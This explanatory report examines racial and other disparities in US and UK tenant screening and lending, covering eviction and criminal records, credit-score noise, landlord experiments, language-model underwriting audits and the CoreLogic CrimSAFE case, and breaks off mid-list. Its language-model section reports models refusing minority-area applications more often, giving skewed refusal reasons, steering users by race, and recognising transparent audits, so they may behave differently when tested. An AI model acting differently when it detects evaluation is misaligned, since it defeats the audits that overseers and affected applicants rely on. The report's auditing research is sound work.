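US court records of evictions give tenants' names and addresses but not their race. Graetz, Gershenson and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive demographic profile of the US evicted population*, matched 38 million cases to Census Bureau data to find out who lived in the homes. Between 2007 and 2016, Black people made up 18.6% of renters and 51.1% of those whose household faced an eviction filing. White people made up 50.5% of renters and 26.3% of those facing a filing. In a typical year, about one in five Black adult renters lived in a household with a filing against it, compared with 4.2% of White adult renters. Hispanic renters had rates close to those of White renters, and Asian renters had the lowest. Black renters were the only group overrepresented in filings. Rejecting applicants with eviction filings therefore disproportionately excludes Black renters but not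 Hispanic renters, whereas a credit-score cut-off is likely to disproportionately exclude both.

Black people made up a smaller share, 43.4%, of those whose household received an eviction judgment. Graetz and colleagues estimated that 7.6 million people faced a filing in an average year and 3.9 million received a judgment. Those totals imply that about 44% of the Black people who faced a filing received a judgment, compared with about 62% of the White people. A landlord who counted only judgments would still exclude Black renters at a much higher rate than White renters, but the disparity would be smaller than if the landlord counted every filing.

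Renters with children, whom the Fair Housing Act protects under familial status, also face more eviction filings. Each year, 10.4% of adult renters living with a child faced a filing, compared with 5.0% of other adult renters. Among Black women with children, the rate was 28.4%. Landlords also name Black women in these cases more often than Black men, so the women are more likely to have a record that a screening company can find. The filings named only 3.2 million of the 7.6 million people affected, so most of them have no such record.

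The matching worked for about 65% of records and less often for Black people, so the real disparity may be larger. Checks using the 2010 census or only counties with better matching gave similar results for most groups. The racial gap persists among renters with the same income. But the data don't record rent arrears, so they can't show whether Black tenants owed more than White tenants who weren't sued, or whether landlords sued Black tenants sooner over the same debt.

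Eviction court records are often unreliable. Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2021), in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, examined 3.6 million records from 12 states and found that on average 22% were either unclear about how the case ended or gave a false picture of the tenant's history. Many of the 22% are ambiguous rather than false, but a screening company can introduce errors by reading an unclear ending as a loss for the tenant. The rate varied most from state to state, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how courts keep their files.

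Correcting or hiding a record later doesn't necessarily help. During the pandemic, Illinois ordered its courts to seal eviction cases, some of which had already been public for months. Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues (2025), in *The “Scarlet E”*, looked for the Cook County cases in a screening-data company's database. More than 96% of the cases that the court sealed after the fact were still there, presumably because the company had already copied them. Fewer than 6% of the cases due for sealing on the day of filing appeared, and nearly all of those came from the first few weeks of the policy. The database also missed many public cases. It held only 68% of those filed in the four months after sealing ended, so two tenants with the same history can get different reports.

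Eviction filings also lead to different outcomes in different places, but a rule that rejects anyone with a filing treats them all alike. In Washington, D.C., courts dismissed 69% of the nonpayment cases that landlords filed in 2018, and 5.5% ended with a forced removal, according to Shelterforce's *Tenant Screening Companies Profit from Eviction Records, Driving Housing Insecurity* (2022). In Cook County, about two-thirds of the filings between 2000 and 2016 led to an eviction order and about a quarter to removal by the sheriff, according to figures cited by Liao and colleagues.

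Tenant advocates and landlords disagree about how much an eviction filing reveals about a tenant. Shelterforce argues that eviction records give no basis for predicting whether someone will keep to a lease. NMHC, a landlords' trade body, suggests in *What Do We Know About Evictions* that filings may help identify financially unstable households. The best evidence comes from landlords' own accounts. For *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (2024), Humphries, Nelson and colleagues obtained monthly ledgers for 5,809 tenancies between 2015 and 2019, mostly in low-income areas of Chicago and other Midwestern cities. When these landlords moved to evict, 90% of the tenants owed at least a month's rent. Using a statistical model, Humphries and colleagues estimate that 85% of these tenants would have missed at least three of the next twelve payments if they had stayed.

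So filings do carry some information about payment, at least in this market and over the following year, and advocates are wrong if they mean otherwise. But a clean record is only weak evidence that a tenant will pay. Half of the tenants missed rent at some point, and landlords tried to evict only about half as many. Tenants whom nobody tried to evict accounted for 38% of the landlords' losses from unpaid rent. Among tenants who fell a month behind for the first time, 39% later repaid everything.

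The ledgers also end when the tenant moves out. A screening report is supposed to predict how someone will treat the next landlord, perhaps several years later, which these data can't test. A tenant who lost a job, fell behind and has since found work has the same filing as one who still can't pay.

Public eviction records can harm tenants, whatever the records predict. When the Illinois policy ended on April 1, 2022, new filings became public again, so Liao and colleagues compared tenants whose landlords filed in the four months before that date with those whose landlords filed in the four months after. Tenants with public cases were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year and 3.1 points more likely to have moved in with people already living at their new address. The study found no detectable rise in the use of homeless services. Liao and colleagues could match only a quarter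 of the tenants to address histories, but it seems likely that a public filing makes it harder for some people to get a lease in their own name.

### Criminal records

Nearly one in three American adults has an arrest record, and police make disproportionately many arrests in poor communities and communities of colour, according to *Tenant Screening With Criminal Background Checks* (May 2022) by Johnson, a senior HUD research official. Background checks are therefore likely to exclude more applicants of colour.

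Background checks contain many mistakes. The University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* describes how the sociologists Lageson and Stewart compared official records with reports from two kinds of company. One kind was a regulated service that a landlord might use, and the other sold unregulated "people search" reports. In this small sample of 101 people, more than half had at least one charge on their reports that wasn't theirs, and about 90% had a real charge missing. Such errors can hurt one applicant and help another, and a landlord can't tell which has happened.

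Warren (2019), in *Success in Housing*, tested how well convictions predict trouble in a tenancy, using data on 10,509 households that lived in the properties of four nonprofit landlords, mainly in Minnesota, between 2010 and 2017. About 28% of the households included an adult with a conviction. Of all tenancies, 14% ended badly, most often because a tenant's behaviour violated the lease. Only 2% ended over unpaid rent, so the study is mainly evidence about conduct. Warren controlled for age, race, sex, income, household type, rent subsidy, and features of the property and neighbourhood. The expected rate of bad endings was 17% for households that had no convictions but were otherwise similar to those that did.

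Of 15 types of offence, 11 had no statistically significant link to a tenancy ending badly. Major drug offences raised the expected rate of bad endings by 9 percentage points, property offences such as theft by 6, assault by 5 and fraud by 4. A felony conviction in the two years before moving in added 10 points, and one from two to five years before added 6. A misdemeanour conviction in the two years before moving in added 5. Older convictions made no significant difference.

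Household type mattered more than most of these. Compared with a single adult under 65, a lone adult with a child was 16 points less likely to have a bad ending, and a household with two or more adults and a child was 24 points less likely. A landlord who cared only about prediction would prefer families with children, but US landlords may not use familial status. Race made no significant difference once Warren controlled for the other factors, which is evidence against the idea that convictions predicted trouble in these buildings only as a proxy for race. Under Prince and Schwarcz's test, the four offences that predicted trouble would probably not be racial proxies, though a filter based on them could still have a disparate impact.

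Warren argues that the estimates probably exaggerate the effect of convictions, because the data lacked past housing problems, mental illness and addiction, which can accompany both convictions and tenancies that end badly. That is a fair point, but the landlords' screening biases the estimates in the opposite direction. They had already turned away the applicants with convictions whom they thought riskiest, and some offences, including arson and major sex crimes, were too rare among tenants to study. The effects might be larger among the people they rejected.

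The same selection distorts the comparison by race, because the data cover people who passed a screen, not everyone who applied. Among adults and children in households with a conviction, 51% were Black and 42% White, compared with 59% and 33% in the other households. Among these tenants, a ban on convictions would fall more heavily on White people. It would also fall more heavily on men, who made up 51% of the conviction group and 38% of the rest.

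Many of these households lived in buildings with staff and social services on site, which may have prevented some trouble. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that there was no effect. For example, "other violent offenses" added about as much risk as fraud, but too few households had such a conviction for the study to rule out chance.

Landlords often justify criminal checks as a way to protect other tenants, but the evidence for this is even thinner. Johnson knew of no validated tool for predicting whether an applicant would harm neighbours or property. Even in criminal justice, where such tools exist, predictions of violence are weak. In a Florida study that Johnson cites, officials had given risk scores to nearly 6,000 people released from jail before trial. Police rearrested 12.5% of the high-risk group for a violent offence, compared with 3.0% of the low-risk group. The high-risk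 group was more dangerous on average, but a landlord who excluded everyone in it would turn away seven people who were not rearrested for violence for every one who was.

### Vouchers and benefit income

Credit scores, filings and convictions all predict trouble to some degree, but receiving a housing voucher seems to predict less of it. In the ledgers that Humphries and colleagues studied, landlords collected 96.7% of the rent due from voucher tenants and 86.2% from tenants without vouchers. They moved to evict 11.9% of voucher tenants and 30.1% of the others, and voucher tenants stayed almost four months longer.

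Part of the payment gap arises because Humphries and colleagues assumed that the public body always paid its share, so only the tenant's share could go missing. The money lost can still be compared. Voucher tenancies had an average total rent of $1,052 a month, so 3.3% unpaid comes to about $35. The others averaged $834, and 13.8% of that is about $115. The gap in evictions doesn't depend directly on the assumption. However, SIEPR's *Regulating evictions* warns that the two groups may differ in other ways, so the voucher may not be the cause. This hardly matters to a landlord choosing between applicants, because a voucher can be a useful signal without being the cause. Landlords may have other reasons to avoid vouchers, but on this evidence the risk of unpaid rent isn't a good one.

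Warren's data support the same conclusion. An extra $100 a month in rent subsidy was associated with a drop of about 1 percentage point in the chance of a bad ending, the same drop as about $500 a month of extra income per person. A minimum-income rule that compares a voucher holder's earnings with the full rent therefore treats some of the tenants whose rent is most secure as risky.

### Mortgage approvals and prices

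The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires US lenders to report individual loans along with the borrower's race, so researchers can study decisions as well as signals. Graetz and colleagues point out that no such law covers private rental housing, where most low-income Americans live.

Much of the research on unequal lending compares applicants with the same credit score. This can reveal bias by loan officers but not disparities caused by the score itself. Blattner and Nelson instead asked how much of the gap in mortgage approvals comes from scores being noisier for some applicants.

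Their reasoning starts from what a sensible lender does with an unreliable number. In the simplest version, with one score and bell-shaped distributions, the lender's best guess about an applicant is

best guess = (1 − w) × average for similar applicants + w × score, where w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of true creditworthiness among applicants, and N is the variance of the noise in the score. If the two are equal, the weight w is 0.5, and the lender counts only 50 points for an applicant who scores 100 above average. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise for minority applicants has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for others. This makes N 4.84 times as large, so w falls to about 0.17 and the lender counts only 17 of the 100 points. Where the average applicant falls short of the lender's cut-off, many good payers can't score high enough to clear it. This can happen even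 if the lender doesn't know anyone's race, because a thin credit file is itself a sign that the score is unreliable.

To estimate the noise in credit scores, Blattner and Nelson studied the extra loans banks make just before US regulators' periodic examinations of whether banks serve their whole community. These extra borrowers would normally have just missed out. If a bank's screening were useless, they would default as often as its average borrower, so the difference between the two default rates shows how informative the screening is. When Blattner and Nelson simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the additional minority approvals went to borrowers whom it would have made sense to approve in the first place.

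The simulation leaves out interest rates and competition between lenders, and it can't fill in the missing credit histories. A thin file also perpetuates itself, because people whom lenders refuse build less of a credit history. But if the estimate is roughly right, a large part of the disparity exists before any lender makes a biased choice.

The evidence is mixed on whether better algorithms help. The research by Fuster and others mentioned in the previous section is discouraging. So is a 2019 study by Bartlett and colleagues, which, according to Blattner and Nelson, found that online lenders' underwriting still produced unequal loan terms. Albanesi and Vamossy's *Credit Scores* (2024) is more hopeful. It compared a widely used credit score with a new machine-learning model of default, which was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor-quality data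 better. These groups moved up in the ranking as a result.

Blattner and Nelson's own machine-learning models performed only about as well as a commercial score, and the gap between groups remained. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the populations studied, since Blattner and Nelson looked at mortgage applicants, who probably have fuller credit files than borrowers in general. The findings are also partly compatible, because a new model can become more accurate for every group without closing the gap between them. It will also raise the scores of some members of a group whom the old score underrated and lower the scores of others whom it overrated, so the group's approvals may rise or fall overall. Each study covers particular models and data, so none shows what a lender's current system does.

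There is much less UK evidence on refusals than on prices. *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics*, a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, modelled mortgage interest rates using risk factors and the type of mortgage. After accounting for these, rates did not appear to differ by ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation or having a health condition. This suggests that people with similar finances who take out the same kind of mortgage are charged similar rates, whichever of these groups they belong to.

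However, different groups had different kinds of mortgage. Borrowers with a health condition tended to have higher initial rates and lower upfront fees, as well as cheaper homes and lower incomes. The regulator's researchers couldn't tell whether these borrowers had chosen such products or had been unable to get others. Controlling for mortgage type removes this difference from the price comparison, so the study would still find equal pricing if lenders or brokers steered some groups towards more expensive products. The model covers only the rates that borrowers pay, so it gives no information about applicants who never got a mortgage.

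The four traits that the regulator tested did not include age or migration, so they also leave out some of the people most likely to have thin credit files. Bakker and colleagues cite research by Dobbie and others that found lending bias against immigrants and older borrowers in the UK.

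## Experiments on landlords, screening tools and language models

Almost none of the evidence so far comes from testing a screening product directly. A direct test would send a company two applicants who differ in one respect, such as a dismissed eviction case, and compare the results. Invented applicants wouldn't work, because the company looks applicants up in credit files and court records, and they would have none. Using real tenants could harm them, because a request for a credit score may lower it. *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) raised this problem and used simulated reports instead.

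Renters can't supply much of the missing information. For its study *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), the Californian campaign group TechEquity asked 1,106 renters which company had screened them. Only 3% named a screening company, and 76% named their landlord or property manager. An auditor who could run applicants through a tool would still need to know which of them went on to pay the rent, and landlords and vendors hold that information. Researchers have mostly tested the landlords who read screening reports and, more recently, language models that might read them instead.

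### How landlords read a report

Most of the 25 sample tenant screening reports that So collected from 20 companies list a tenant's records without assessing them. One gives a sum of money without showing whether the landlord claimed it or a judge ordered it. Many present an arrest, a charge and a sentence as one event, although only 18.9% of felony arrests in New York in 2019 led to a conviction.

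In the experiment, 209 people who said they were landlords each judged 25 simulated reports, for a total of 5,225 decisions. They were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Five of the 25 reports were clean, ten contained an eviction record and ten a criminal record. Every report showed a "fair" credit score and left out the applicant's name. Landlords could accept the applicant, accept with a deposit of up to three months' rent, or refuse.

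Each landlord saw one of three formats. Some saw only that a record existed, a format at issue in a 2018 US lawsuit. Others saw the details, such as whether a court had dismissed the case. The rest saw a risk label (low, mid or high) and had to click a link to get the details. The published results are odds ratios, which convert into these approval rates, counting a conditional yes as a yes:

| Applicant's record | Record only | Record with details | Risk label, details behind a link |
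|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Eviction case filed, dismissed or settled | 74% | 74% | 65% |
| Eviction judgment | 73% | 68% | 42% |
| Arrest or misdemeanour conviction | 72% | 67% | 57% |
| Felony conviction or sex-offender registration | 75% | 55% | 38% |

Showing landlords the details of eviction cases did not help tenants whose case had ended without a judgment. Landlords accepted 74% of these tenants whether or not they could see the outcome, and the small gap between them and tenants with a judgment (74% against 68%) could be chance. Landlords did use the details of criminal records, mostly against people with felonies. Consistent with this, about half of the landlords described a blanket approach to eviction records in their written comments, while 60% said they weighed the particulars of a crime. One wrote, "I basically wouldn't rent to anyone with an eviction", regardless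 of how the case had ended.

The risk label had a much larger effect. It cut approvals of tenants with an eviction judgment from 73% to 42%, and of people with a felony from 75% to 38%. So calls this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's verdict when other valid information is available. That reading is reasonable but probably incomplete. Landlords who saw labels distinguished dismissed cases from judgments far better than landlords who saw details did (a gap of 23 points, compared with 7), so the label also gave landlords information they had trouble extracting from court records. And because landlords had to follow a link to see the details, the experiment can't separate the label's influence from the inconvenience of looking further.

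It looks worrying that landlords acted on labels with so little evidence behind them. In the experiment, So assigned the labels by type of record, drawing on HUD's 2016 guidance, and had no data on whether such tenants pay their rent. Among applicants accepted with a deposit, showing the label added roughly 0.35 months' rent to the deposit for a "mid" record and 0.4 for a "high" one, beyond what the same records added when landlords saw no label. Conditional approvals made up about 40% of all decisions, so counting only refusals would miss much of the penalty.

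The reports had no names, so these landlords couldn't discriminate by race directly, but their use of the records could still disadvantage Black applicants. Suppose 20% of Black applicants and 4% of White applicants have an eviction filing, roughly the annual difference that Graetz and colleagues found among renters. A rule that rejected everyone with a filing and approved 95% of everyone else would accept 76% of Black applicants and 91% of White applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.83. Landlords who behaved like those shown the risk label would accept 89% and 94%, a ratio of 0.95, so even landlords who overweight the label would create a smaller disparity here than the automatic rule.

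The participants may not be typical of landlords. Nobody verified that they were landlords, 87% managed fewer than ten homes, and they lost nothing by deciding wrongly, whereas a real landlord who refuses an applicant may be left with an empty home. Small landlords also run fewer checks than was assumed in the experiment. Earlier research cited by So found that 44% of landlords with one to five homes ran credit checks, 59% checked for evictions and 56% checked for criminal records.

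### What landlords say they do

Surveys and interviews cover real decisions but rely on landlords' accounts of them. TechEquity surveyed 407 Californian landlords, as well as renters, in January and February 2024. Of the landlords, 37% said they follow the screening company's score or recommendation, and 60% said they review it individually against the tenant's other characteristics.

This figure is easy to confuse with another from the same survey, the 38% of landlords who receive a recommendation or a score but no underlying reports. TechEquity treats these landlords as relying on the company's analysis, but they can still phone a previous landlord or look at a payslip.

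The 37% figure is also less reliable than it looks. TechEquity reports that these landlords follow the recommendation "without additional discretion", but the survey answer they chose was only "Follow the recommendation/score". About half of the landlords used Zillow, which, according to TechEquity, passes on records without adding its own recommendation, so some may have counted an ordinary credit score as a recommendation. TechEquity then applies the 37% to California's 5.9 million renter households and suggests that up to 2.2 million face screening that breaks the Fair Housing Act. That doesn't follow, because the 37% is a share of landlords, not households, and following a recommendation isn't in itself illegal.

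TechEquity also found that smaller landlords were overrepresented among those who follow the recommendation. Landlords with one to four homes made up 57% of the sample and 62% of the followers, a difference of roughly seven people out of about 150 followers.

About 58% of these landlords said they would automatically refuse an applicant who failed their eviction-history standard, and 39% said they would refuse one who failed their income standard. But most applicants with an eviction record were accepted by So's participants. The two results are hard to compare, because each surveyed landlord had their own standard in mind, and some standards exclude only applicants with eviction judgments.

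People who help renters describe landlords as less flexible than landlords describe themselves. NCLC's *Digital Denials* (2023) surveyed lawyers, advocates and housing counsellors. According to TechEquity's citation of the survey, 54% said private landlords rarely consider extenuating circumstances and 24% said they never do. These respondents mostly meet tenants who are in trouble, so they probably see the strictest landlords.

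None of these surveys links the tools to racial disparities. Black and Latino renters in TechEquity's survey reported being accepted considerably less often than White renters, even after controls for income, but TechEquity acknowledges that this doesn't show that automated screening caused the gap.

The sociologists Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed and observed 157 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, D.C. Renters often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial stereotypes to seem like good tenants, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021). Larger landlords relied on software and formal rules, while smaller ones relied on gut feeling and informal contact, as So recounts.

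Most of these landlords were choosing among applicants of the same race because the cities are so segregated (the starting point of the research in the American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination*). A landlord whose applicants are all Black has no racial gap in approvals, however much a stereotype shapes which of them he accepts. The usual statistics, such as an adverse impact ratio calculated for each building, would not detect the stereotype's effect.

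Interviews by Wallace and colleagues in England help explain why agents override referencing results so often. One insurer told them that a fully automated system would "switch off a load of business". Agents keep this discretion partly because refusing applicants costs money, so it may shrink where tenants are plentiful. The interviews also covered applicants on short job contracts. Landlords used to be able to give a six-month tenancy to someone with a six-month contract, but one referencing firm expected them to decline such applicants after fixed-term tenancies ended. Short contracts are probably more common among the young people and migrants who already do badly in referencing, so a reform meant to give tenants security could make contract length a stronger proxy for age or nationality. The interviews can't show whether the firm's prediction came true.

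### What happens when landlords lose a signal

If credit scores and eviction records act as proxies for race, one remedy is to restrict landlords' use of them. Minneapolis did this in 2020, limiting the use of background checks, eviction history, credit history and minimum incomes in rental applications. Gorzig and Rho (2025), in *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*, tested how landlords responded.

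Gorzig and Rho studied Minneapolis's limits on rental screening with a correspondence study, in which researchers send similar enquiries under different names and compare the replies. These studies have also found discrimination in places without such limits. One described by J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments, found that US property managers replied less often to Black and Hispanic names, by amounts that varied between cities. Gorzig and Rho emailed advertisers under names that Americans strongly associate with White, Black or Somali people. The Minneapolis Fed's *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening* reports that they did this for six months before the limits took effect and six months after, covering more than 6,700 listings in Minneapolis and neighbouring St. Paul, a similar market without the limits.

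Discrimination against both Black and Somali names rose after the rule. A summary of the research, *The Impact of Limiting Applicant Information on Rental Housing Discrimination*, reports that the rise was largest for men, for homes with two or more bedrooms, and in historically Black neighbourhoods.

The lending formula in the previous section may explain why, since it gives more weight to the average for similar applicants when an applicant's own score is noisy. A landlord who can't use a score has only an average to go on, and may infer which average applies from the applicant's name. If so, the credit report had been a proxy for race, but it had also helped individual Black applicants avoid being judged by their names, which were a worse proxy.

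The study does not show that such rules backfire overall. Its invented applicants had no records, so it measures the harm to people the landlord judges by name but not the benefit to people with an old eviction or a low score, many of whom are Black. It also covers only the landlord's first reply, before any screening, so a renter with an eviction filing might get fewer replies under these rules but more offers.

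The timing also makes the rule's effect harder to isolate, because in 2020 Minneapolis went through the pandemic and the aftermath of the police killing of George Floyd. The comparison with St. Paul should remove effects common to both cities, but anything else that changed landlords' behaviour more in Minneapolis would look like an effect of the rule.

A law can also give landlords a new signal to screen on. Landlords in England must check a prospective tenant's immigration status, which gives them a reason to prefer applicants with the most familiar documents. *Does Digital Status Unlawfully Penalise EU Citizens Accessing the UK's Private Rented Sector* (Meers, 2024) examines the case of EU citizens who hold their status only in digital form. A landlord who turns one of them away to avoid an unfamiliar check may have no view about nationality, but the effect closely follows nationality.

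### Language models as underwriters

Language models are easier to audit than commercial screening tools. A researcher can give a model thousands of invented applications and change one detail at a time, without needing a credit file or harming anyone. But the results show how a model behaves under a researcher's instructions, not how any lender uses it.

The early experiments tested for disparate treatment by giving the model the applicant's race. In 2024 Bowen and others used 1,000 real mortgage records to build 6,000 applications with different races and credit scores, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo assess them, and found racial disparities in its decisions. Cook and Kazinnik varied only the stated race of simulated applicants and found gaps larger than those in historical lending. Both accounts come from *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a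 model doesn't need a proxy for race when it is given the applicant's race.

Agarwal and colleagues left out the applicant's race and changed the neighbourhood. They started with real applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all from areas with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population in five states. For each one they found a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. They then paired two versions of the application that had the same income, loan, debts and loan-to-value ratio, and differed only in the area's relative income and percentage of minority residents. They ran the resulting 8,373 pairs through four small open models.

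Three of the four models refused applications from minority areas significantly more often than the same applications from White areas. Averaged over states and groups, the gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted to finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5. For Mistral, the fourth model, it was only 0.6. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications from the Hispanic area and 34.0% of the same applications from the White area.

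Mistral still treated the two versions of an application differently when it gave reasons for refusal. US lenders report these reasons under nine standard codes, and the models had to choose among them. Where Mistral refused both versions, it chose "Other" for 51.3% of those from Hispanic areas in New York and 7.7% of the matching versions from White areas. For minority areas, Llama 3.1 cited inadequate collateral more often, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical, and the finance model cited credit history more often, although the application contained none. An audit that counted only approvals would pass Mistral and miss the difference in its reasons. That difference matters because an applicant can dispute a wrong debt figure but not a reason given only as "Other".

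Agarwal and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair. One instruction was explicit that neighbourhood demographics must not affect the decision. Another cast the model as a fair-lending examiner and described such influence as illegal. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore demographics | Cast as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
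| Llama adapted to finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Only one of these changes is a clear improvement, and it left almost half the gap. A milder instruction to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. Under the same instruction, three of the four models (all except Llama 3.1) favoured the reason "Other" for minority areas in more of the state and group comparisons than before.

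The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, so the models didn't have to infer it from an address. The experiment shows that they react to a neighbourhood's racial make-up when a lender supplies it, which is closer to redlining than to a postcode acting as a proxy for risk. A lender could prevent this by deleting the percentage from the prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would infer an area's racial make-up from its name or postcode, which matters more for a lender who has already removed the obvious inputs.

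The applications also lacked a credit score, savings and employment history, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had little other information. The researchers put every prompt in a single format that wasn't native to the models, which may have weakened the fairness instructions. The models are also small and old, and lenders who use language models for underwriting would probably choose much more capable ones.

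Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. They fixed their main test before collecting any data. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned was significant after correction for the number of tests. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted disparities of known size and recovered them in proportion, so the lack of significant results probably isn't just due to an insensitive method.

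The two audits are compatible, since a name is a weaker cue than a stated minority percentage and the models differ. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognised a transparent audit nearly every time, and that they scored otherwise identical applications as ties whether the difference was race or a hobby. A model that recognises a test and treats the applicants alike may not do so with a real application, where there is no obvious comparison. The order in which candidates appeared mattered as much as any demographic effect, so an audit that always listed one group first could also find a bias that had nothing to do with the group.

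*AgentFairBench* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias reduced disparities in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the tests included realistic context. The benchmark tests models as agents that take several steps before making decisions in lending and other fields, and it records how often they ask for more information. That measure is useful because a model could approve two groups equally often but demand extra documents from one of them, much as a landlord might accept a tenant only with a guarantor.

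Some of the harm to renters may occur before they apply. Steering means showing people homes in different areas because of their race, and testers have long detected it by sending matched pairs of buyers to the same agent. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) examines steering by language models that help people search for housing, and describes a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 steered users by race. Without information about a user's race, GPT-4 gave recommendations that most closely resembled those it gave to White users. Renters steered this way never apply for the homes left off the list, so the harm doesn't appear in landlords' refusals or approval rates.

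## US cases against tenant-screening companies and landlords

Researchers have rarely been able to look inside a commercial screening product. Lawsuits sometimes reveal how one works, because a company that goes to trial has to produce its contracts, settings and training slides, and its staff have to testify. The two most informative US cases both involve CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, later renamed SafeRent Solutions, which won a suit over a product that filters criminal records and settled one over a product that scores applicants. Landlords chose what the filter counted against an applicant, but the company decided what went into the score, and landlords set only the pass mark.

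### A filter that the landlord sets

Mikhail Arroyo, a Latino man in Connecticut, lost the ability to walk and talk after an accident in July 2015. In April 2016 his mother Carmen, his court-appointed conservator, asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so that he could leave his nursing home and live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building and more than 120,000 other homes, screened him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal-records filter, and refused him because of a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from the year before his accident.

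The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023), issued after a ten-day trial, describes how the filter works. The landlord fills in a grid that pairs 36 kinds of offence with four types of record (felony convictions, felony charges, other convictions and other charges). In each of the 144 boxes, the landlord enters how many years back the software should look, up to 99 for a conviction and seven for a charge. If WinnResidential had entered one year for minor theft charges, the software would presumably have ignored Arroyo's, which was nearly two years old.

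CoreLogic also sold an unfiltered search, which found a criminal record for 14% of applicants. CrimSAFE found one for 6% of the same applicants over the same period. This weakens the claim that the software itself shut people out, because a landlord using the unfiltered search would have had more records to hold against them. However, that landlord would at least have seen what the records were.

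By default, every CrimSAFE user can see the full record. WinnResidential had restricted the details to senior managers because its executives worried that leasing commissions would influence the decisions of on-site staff. The property manager in Arroyo's building therefore saw only the words "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to verify the records and follow the company's screening policies. She couldn't verify the records, and she told Carmen Arroyo that her son's application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

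CoreLogic didn't help much either. It first asked for a power of attorney, which Mikhail Arroyo was unable to grant, and later for a copy of the conservatorship certificate with a visible court seal, which his mother never sent. She learned about the charge only in December 2016, after the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit, had taken up the case. A Pennsylvania court confirmed in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential let Arroyo move in that June, 14 months after it refused him, and later paid $50,000 to settle a state discrimination complaint.

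The landlord had some warning that its settings were risky. Three weeks before the refusal, HUD issued guidance that a landlord could not justify excluding people for arrests that never led to a conviction. CoreLogic emailed the guidance to its customers, and a WinnResidential vice president replied that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers. Ten days later, the old settings still flagged a charge with no conviction.

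### The trial ruling and the appeal

Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic, arguing that its criminal-record screening product, CrimSAFE, disproportionately excluded Latino and Black applicants. The trial judge ruled for the company on those claims on July 20, 2023. She found that the landlord decided which records mattered, who could see them, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept the applicant. She concluded that CoreLogic's connection to the refusal was too "tenuous" for the Fair Housing Act to apply.

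Some evidence suggested that CrimSAFE made the leasing decisions. In a 2015 proposal to potential clients, CoreLogic promised that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". On the settings screen, landlords entered how many years they wanted to "decline" someone, and clients were warned on a training slide that they would get "high declines" if they failed to configure every category. A regional manager at WinnResidential testified that he thought CrimSAFE made the decision. The judge gave little weight to the marketing language, much of which was old, or to the manager, who remembered almost nothing about the case.

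She also found that when clients asked for advice on settings, CoreLogic's staff described what other clients had chosen but made no recommendation. This is slightly at odds with a January 2019 summary for WinnResidential, in which CoreLogic suggested "possibly" increasing the settings if the properties had trouble with a "criminal element", though that summary dates from well after the refusal.

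In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit reached the same result as the trial court for different reasons. The trial judge had first asked whether the Fair Housing Act covered a company like CoreLogic at all. The appeal judges thought this was the wrong question. The Act forbids making a home "unavailable" because of a protected trait, and it exempts no type of defendant. Courts have already applied it to banks, towns and real estate agents. Congress also wrote an exception for landlords who exclude people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs, which would be pointless if the Act didn't cover decisions based on criminal records.

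A screening company can therefore be liable in principle, but Arroyo lost at the first step of the three-step disparate impact test, which requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant's practice caused the harm. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that the Act requires proximate cause, meaning a direct relation between the conduct and the injury, and that foreseeability isn't enough. The Second Circuit takes this to mean that liability generally extends only to harm at the first link in the causal chain after the defendant's conduct. After CoreLogic supplied the software and before the refusal, WinnResidential had chosen the settings, limited who could see the records, chosen the wording of the report and decided whether to look further.

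Arroyo's lawyers raised four objections, and the court rejected them all:

- They argued that it was enough for CrimSAFE to make housing harder to obtain. The judges answered that countless actions by countless people make housing harder to obtain, and that the Act doesn't provide a remedy for all of them.
- They argued that CoreLogic could have limited the settings, for example by leaving out old records and charges without convictions. The judges answered that federal credit-reporting law allows companies to report charges less than seven years old, and that blaming a vendor for not restricting information would stretch liability far beyond the first step.
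- They argued that CoreLogic had kept the details from the staff who dealt with applicants. The trial evidence showed that WinnResidential had done this by changing a default.
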